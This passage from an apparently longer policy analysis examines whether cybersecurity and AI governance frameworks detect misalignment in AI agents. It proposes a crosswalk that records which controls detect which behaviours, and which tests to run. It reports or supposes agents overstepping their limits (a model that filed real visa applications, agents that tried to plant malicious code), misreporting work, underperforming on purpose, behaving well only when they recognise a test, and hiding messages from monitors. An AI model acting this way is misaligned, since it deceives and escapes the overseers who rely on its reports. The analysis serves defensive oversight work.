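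A company may also be secure on the day of its audit but insecure for much of the year. A payment card assessor told the researchers that companies often delay repairs, then assign one or two people to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. Auditors certified the retailer Target under PCI DSS in September 2013, and two months later a breach there exposed 40 million payment cards. The certificate alone is not enough to determine whether the cause was the standard's narrow scope, a weak audit or a lapse after the audit.

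### Laws that protect firms for following a framework

Some laws reward compliance. Ohio's 2018 data protection law, set out in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives companies an affirmative defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. To use it, a company must prove that it followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 or the ISO 27000 standards. PCI DSS counts only in combination with another framework on the list. When a framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

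Such a defence gives companies little reason to deal with risks that the framework omits. Ohio's legislators partly guarded against this by requiring programmes to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards" to the security of the information. A company that knew about a threat could therefore have trouble defending a programme that ignored it, while one that had never considered the threat would be in a better position.

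The protection is also uncertain. The law firm Vorys, in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, points out that conformity may be hard to prove because many of the named frameworks have no certification process. Choi, in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, considers NIST's recent frameworks a poor basis for deciding who was careful enough, because they avoid concrete measures and outcomes and accept a wide range of practices. If almost any programme can conform, conformity is weak evidence that a company was careful.

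Colorado's original AI Act applied the same idea to AI, but with stricter conditions. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a company facing action by the state's attorney general had to have found and corrected the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to be otherwise complying with a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The requirement to find and correct the violation improved on Ohio's approach, because paperwork alone would not have been enough. But the Act was about discrimination by AI systems, and a company could have qualified without checking whether its system might deceive anyone.

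Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law replaces the defence with a 60-day period for correcting violations after notice, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Companies so lose one reason to treat a framework as legal protection. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the state also dropped the duties to run a risk management programme and assess impacts every year, so companies have less reason to look for problems.

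### Evidence that baseline standards help

Standards can still be useful. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies organisations that adopt five basic protections: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, control of user access and malware protection. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), reports that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. In February 2026, the UK government's *Businesses urged to "lock the door" on cyber criminals* cited the latest figure, 92 per cent, as "proving it works".

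The figures are encouraging but do not prove that certification caused the difference. Fewer than 1 per cent of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. These organisations may already have been unusually careful, a possibility DSIT acknowledges. Most certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections anyway.

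Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 uncertified firms make 100 claims and 1,000 certified firms make 8, or 92 per cent fewer. If the certified firms would have made only 20 claims without the scheme because they were already careful, the scheme prevented 12 of those 20. That 60 per cent reduction would still be a large benefit. However, 35 per cent of the certified organisations surveyed first joined mainly because government contracts required it, so concern about security does not explain every certificate.

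Direct tests of the protections avoid this problem. DSIT cites a 2015 evaluation in which the five protections dealt with 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none when the protections were absent. This is stronger evidence that the protections work when organisations use them properly, but it does not show that every certified organisation does so, because the basic certificate relies on self-assessment. The more demanding version includes independent testing.

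The survey also suggests that an organisation can meet a broad management standard and still lack specific protections. Of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because ISO 27001, like ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard.

Cyber Essentials deals only with common attacks from the internet. Its insurance figures provide little evidence about skilled attackers who choose a particular target, and none about an AI agent that misreports its own work. Its success supports writing short, specific controls against known problems.

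### Where a missing risk belongs

Omitting a risk from a standard is the first kind of failure. Better auditors cannot correct it, because they check a company against the standard's text. A more sincere company cannot correct it either, unless it already knows about the risk.

How an AI framework is likely to fail depends on its coverage level. At level 0, the framework omits misalignment. At level 1, the wording is so general that an organization can comply without looking for misalignment, so the third failure becomes likely too. At level 4, the main danger is in the audit. A regulator that received evidence under the EU Code but checked only whether a test took place could repeat the mistake of the assessors who saw a login screen and assumed that it worked.

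## Do existing security controls cover misalignment once it is mapped on to them?

Existing security controls cover misalignment only in part. They can limit what a misaligned agent does, which helps most against power-seeking, but they rarely reveal that an agent is misreporting its work or pursuing the wrong goal. Crosswalks of AI frameworks tend to obscure this difference because they put misalignment under a broad heading, such as human oversight or security, that already has many controls.

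### Eight domains, none of them misalignment

Dhiman combines ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act so that an organisation can keep one library of controls and one body of evidence for all three. He sorts their contents into eight domains and lists where each domain mainly appears in each framework. Misalignment is not a domain, so an analyst would probably look for it under one of these four:

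| Domain | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | What a misaligned system would also call for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and autonomy | Human oversight | Human-AI configuration; Govern | Oversight controls | A check that the system tells its overseers the truth |
| Robustness, accuracy and security | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Safe, secure, resilient, valid and reliable systems | Lifecycle and security controls | A test of which goal the system pursues |
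| Lifecycle monitoring | Monitoring after release; incident reports | Manage | Clauses on checking and improvement | A list of signs to look for |
| Value chain and general-purpose AI | Duties on general-purpose models and supply chains | Value chain and component integration | Supplier controls | An assessment of loss of control |

"Human-AI configuration" is also the name of a risk in NIST's Generative AI Profile. NIST removed that risk's wording on misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour before publication, so a link to the final text takes readers to a risk about people trusting a system too much, rather than to misalignment.

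The row on general-purpose AI could mislead a developer more seriously. It lists the EU's duties for the most advanced models, which the Code of Practice interprets as covering loss of control, beside supplier controls. A developer with good supplier checks might think it had met much of the EU's requirement without testing its own model for deception.

Dhiman does not claim that the items in a row of his table are equivalent. He criticises ordinary crosswalks for implying that the three frameworks are largely interchangeable. His example is an ISO certificate, which shows that an organisation runs a proper management system but not that a particular high-risk system complies with EU law. He also wants organisations to record a system's risk under each framework separately, so that a favourable internal measurement cannot override a legal classification. But his table does not mark which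 items are equivalent, which partly match and which only share a topic.

The domains also come from what the three frameworks share, so a risk that only one of them covers in detail is unlikely to get its own row. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 each score 1 for all three behaviours, so neither has a specific test that a crosswalk could link to. Dhiman notes that NIST has published its own crosswalks between its framework and international standards. These crosswalks cannot add a specific test where both documents have only general provisions.

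Dhiman's method for tracing a principle down to evidence helps show the gap. He moves from protection against discrimination to a fairness policy, a way to measure bias, a legal duty on data, and finally a documented bias evaluation. For deceptive behaviour, an organisation could start with transparency and write a policy on oversight. It would need a way to measure how often the system misleads its overseers, but none of the three frameworks specifies one. The final record would show only that a person had overseen the system.

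One of Dhiman's worked examples has the same weakness. A system ranks medical scans by urgency, and the organisation documents human oversight by recording that a radiologist remains the decision-maker. Suppose the system has learned to favour scans from one type of machine, because most urgent cases in its training data came from that type. The radiologist would still read every scan, but in the wrong order, so an urgent patient could wait for hours even though the oversight record was accurate.

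Other comparisons give even less information about how items relate. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* rates the NIST taxonomy of attacks as "partial" on six of its seven dimensions, which could mean nearly complete coverage or almost none. It also gives OWASP a single column, although OWASP's agent list covers misaligned agents much better than its LLM list does. Microsoft's crosswalk between the OWASP agent list and its own products omits the half of the rogue agents entry that concerns drift.

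### The tags in the October guidance

In the October 2026 US guidance on control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA tag many of their recommendations with codes for outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. The table shows the 13 recommendations from 1.1 to 2.3, with a short description of each tagged outcome.

| Recommendation | Tag | What the tagged outcome covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Limit agents' access to what their tasks need | PR.AA-05 | Access permissions, including least privilege |
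| 1.2 Use computing environments once and limit communication between agents | PR.IR-01 | Protecting networks from unauthorised access and use |
| 1.3 Tell agents the scope and limits of their task | None | – |
| 1.4 Restrict ways for agents to persist or communicate without authorisation | ID.RA-05, PR.IR-01 | Understanding risk; protecting networks |
| 1.5 Limit agents' network access | PR.IR-01 | Protecting networks |
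| 1.6 Set a policy for responding to defined scenarios, with automated enforcement | None; cites SP 800-61 | – |
| 1.7 Build ways to stop agents quickly | RS.MI-01 | Containing incidents |
| 1.8 Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses | ID.RA-05, ID.RA-06 | Understanding risk; choosing responses |
| 1.9 Test the controls before using them | ID.IM-02 | Learning from security tests |
| 1.10 Follow good engineering practice | PR.DS-01, PR.PS-06 | Protecting stored data; secure software development |
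| 2.1 Define signs, criteria and severity scores for incidents | ID.RA-06, RS.MA-03 | Choosing responses; ranking incidents |
| 2.2 Run drills | ID.IM-02 | Learning from exercises |
| 2.3 Accept reports from outsiders | None; cites SP 800-61 | – |

Ten of the 13 recommendations have a tag, including least privilege. But the recommendation to tell agents the limits of their task has no tag or other reference. The other two untagged recommendations cite only SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents.

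The three untagged recommendations cover the limits an operator sets, the response the operator plans, and what outsiders tell the operator. All three concern what people want or know, rather than the state of a computer system. This information helps the operator decide whether an agent's action was acceptable, which a firewall cannot do.

A recommendation without a tag may still have a counterpart in the Cybersecurity Framework. The framework includes outcomes on incident response plans and on handling reports of vulnerabilities, so the agencies could probably have tagged recommendations 1.6 and 2.3. Recommendation 1.3 is harder to place because the closest outcomes concern training staff and telling them their responsibilities, and the framework does not treat software as staff.

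That recommendation is also important, even though it has no tag. Whether something counts as a control incident depends on the limits the operator set, and under 1.3 the operator states those limits to the agent. A company that adopted only the recommendations whose tags match its existing security programme would restrict its agents' access but might never tell them what they must not do with it. After an incident, the company could struggle to show that an agent had exceeded its task.

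The existing tags can also overstate coverage, because the agencies don't state the type of each relationship. The link for least privilege is close to a subset, since a company that already limits every account to the minimum access meets recommendation 1.1 as long as it treats agents as accounts. The link for communication between agents is only an overlap, since a company could keep every intruder off its network and still let its own agents leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's did. The link for recommendation 1.8 covers even less of the recommendation, because a company can assess its risks thoroughly while considering only human hackers.

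The NSA press release is even narrower than the guidance. Its only examples of control incidents are unsanctioned network activity, data theft and compromised systems, all of which security teams already watch for.

### The argument that controls work whatever the cause

Defenders of existing frameworks could reply that the label doesn't matter. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent can do harm only through its actions.
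2. Limits on access restrict those actions, and logs reveal them.
3. Both controls work whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or a wrong goal.

If all three are true, a framework that requires access limits and logging covers misalignment even if it never mentions it.

Many security controls for AI agents would also help against misalignment. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a Center for a New American Security submission to the US government, lists ten factors that determine how secure an agent is. Six would help even without an attacker: permissions, isolation, monitoring, reversible actions, logging and human checkpoints. Three others, the security of inputs, plans and data flows, mainly stop an attacker from redirecting the agent. An attacker could exploit the last factor, persistent memory, and a misaligned agent could use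 it to leave notes for later.

Hayum and colleagues also point out that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but may never find the root cause of an agent's behaviour because it emerges from billions of learned parameters. Companies therefore need controls that work even when the cause is unknown, as Hugging Face's did in July.

### Harm within permitted access

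Access limits don't stop an agent from misusing the access it is allowed, which can be enough to do harm. In the UK exercise, agents used permitted internet access to try to plant malicious code in a public project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given them that access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker.

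The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered the design of the evaluations and their environments. The design matters because cutting off internet access prevents an agent from attacking strangers, but the test may then not show what a real attacker could do.

An agent can also cause trouble without compromising any system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Because the website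 was open to the public, a control against unauthorised access to the department's systems would not have stopped the model, but restricting it to a strict list of approved websites would have.

Such a list helps less when the agent needs the access it misuses. Suppose a shop lets its refund agent issue up to 200 refunds a day, each for £100 or less. An agent that had learned to keep customers happy whatever the consequences could give away 200 × £100 = £20,000 a day without breaking either limit. The shop could lower the limits, but it would have to refuse or delay some genuine refunds.

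Logs record actions but do not restrict them, so they help only if someone reads them and recognises the problem. The refund agent's log would show a series of ordinary payments. Hayum and colleagues warn that an agent's failures may produce subtly wrong outputs that are hard to distinguish from correct ones. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

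The premise that harm passes through actions has an exception, because a model can also do harm by holding back, as when it deliberately performs badly on a safety test. Access limits cannot make it try harder, and a log would show only a wrong answer.

### Tests that the system can recognise

Security teams usually assume that a control will work in use as it did in testing. This is reasonable for a firewall, which works the same way whether or not it is being audited. It is also reasonable for the simplest limits on agents, such as a read-only password, because a tester doesn't need the agent's cooperation to check whether the password allows changes to a file.

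The assumption is weaker when the test is of the agent's own behaviour. Hayum and colleagues point out that nobody can test an agent exhaustively, because the same input can produce different results. Suppose an agent misreports its work on one task in 1,000, independently each time. The chance that 500 tests reveal no misreporting is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. With 3,000 tests, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But if the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, all 3,000 results could be clean however it behaves in use.

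Repairs are also hard to confirm. According to Hayum and colleagues, developers can fix a flaw in ordinary software line by line and test the result, but after retraining an agent, they may not know whether the fix works in other contexts. If a security framework requires proof that a vulnerability has been closed, a developer may therefore be unable to provide it.

Outside testers can help, but different tests need different skills. Johnson reports that critics want Anthropic and OpenAI to rely less on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why the companies don't use more established cybersecurity firms. Such a firm may be better at finding a hole in a sandbox but have less experience judging whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so a developer probably needs both kinds of tester.

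### What a company cannot learn about an agent it buys

Most companies that use agents did not train the models behind them, so they have to rely on the developer for evidence about what the model learned.

Checks on an agent's identity do little to address misalignment. Hayum and colleagues describe Agent2Agent, a Google protocol for secure communication between agents. It protects the confidentiality and integrity of the channel, but it does not verify who built the other agent, which model it runs or how its surrounding software works. A shop's refund agent could therefore communicate securely with a supplier's misaligned agent.

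Hayum and colleagues suggest that each agent could carry a statement of its intended goals, so that monitors could compare the agent's behaviour with the statement. This resembles recommendation 1.3 in the US guidance and would give a buyer something definite to check. But the statement would show the goals people intended, and the agent might have learned different ones.

Developers and their customers also need to agree on who checks what. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its report lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those responsibilities are clear, a shop may assume that the developer has tested for deception, while the developer assumes that the shop will check the agent's reports against the shop's bank records.

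### Is a misaligned agent like a disloyal employee?

Shah and colleagues and the EU Code both compare a model to an untrusted insider, and the comparison works well for access. Like a misaligned model, a disloyal employee has legitimate passwords, knows the company's systems and can hide harmful acts among ordinary ones. Companies respond by limiting what each person can reach, requiring a second person to approve large payments, and keeping logs that staff cannot edit. They can do all of this without knowing who is disloyal or why.

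However, some insider controls assume that the insider is human:

- **Independence.** A second approver is useful because two employees are unlikely to share the same dishonest plan. Two copies of one model may share the same fault. Hayum and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary-looking text under the watch of equally capable systems, and more powerful models did this better.
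- **Deterrence.** Logs discourage employees partly because they fear dismissal or prison. Nobody has shown that similar threats reliably restrain a model.
- **Scale.** A dishonest clerk can process only so many false invoices in a day. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- **Awareness.** A thief usually knows that the money belongs to someone else. The CoinRun agent had no rule to break and nothing to hide, so an investigator looking for signs of guilt would have found none.

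In other ways, companies have more power over agents than over employees. A developer can run the same model through thousands of situations, return it to an earlier version and often read its written reasoning. A company that only applied its insider programme to agents would not use these extra controls.

Security controls can therefore limit damage whatever its cause, and access limits and logs are worth having against any misaligned agent. But requiring them is not enough to cover misalignment. A framework that requires only these controls, in general terms, scores 1 on the coverage scale for each behaviour, because a company could comply without ever looking for deception or a wrong goal.

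### What a sound crosswalk would record

A crosswalk could show this difference by treating each behaviour as something an organisation has to detect and stating how well an existing control detects it. The table shows how this might look for three familiar controls.

| Behaviour to detect | Closest existing control | Relationship | What is missing | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Least privilege, with regular reviews of access | Intersects | A check for access that the agent gained by itself | Leave a password that the task doesn't require within reach, and record whether the agent uses it |
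| Deceptive behaviour | Logs that the agent cannot edit | Intersects | A comparison between the logs and the agent's own account | Set a task that the agent cannot complete, and see what it reports |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Tests for security weaknesses | No relationship | Any check on which goal the agent follows | Create situations in which the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different actions |

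The types of relationship come from the set theory mappings that NIST recommends for other standards. "No relationship" is the most useful entry in the table, because a blank cell would leave it unclear whether there is a gap. The US agencies could make the same distinction in their guidance by marking recommendation 1.3 as having no counterpart in the Cybersecurity Framework, if that is what they concluded. NIST's planned update of SP 800-61 would be a good opportunity to replace the general references for 1.6 and 2.3 with specific ones.

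Each named behaviour needs a test because a relationship type describes only the documents. Dhiman wants every control to link back to its sources and forward to the evidence an auditor would examine. If the evidence for deceptive behaviour had to be a test result, an organisation could not submit a policy on human oversight instead. He also keeps his links machine-readable and under version control, which should make it easier to find which ones a revised standard affects.

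Vendors may resist publishing such tables, since an entry of "no relationship" could make a product harder to sell. Buyers could still ask for them, and even a small company could run some of the tests. The shop could connect its refund agent to a copy of the payment system that rejects every refund, then read the agent's report. If the agent claimed that customers had received their money, the shop would know not to rely on its reports, even if it knew nothing about how the developer trained the model. A truthful report would be weaker evidence, so the shop should keep comparing the agent's reports with its bank records after the test.
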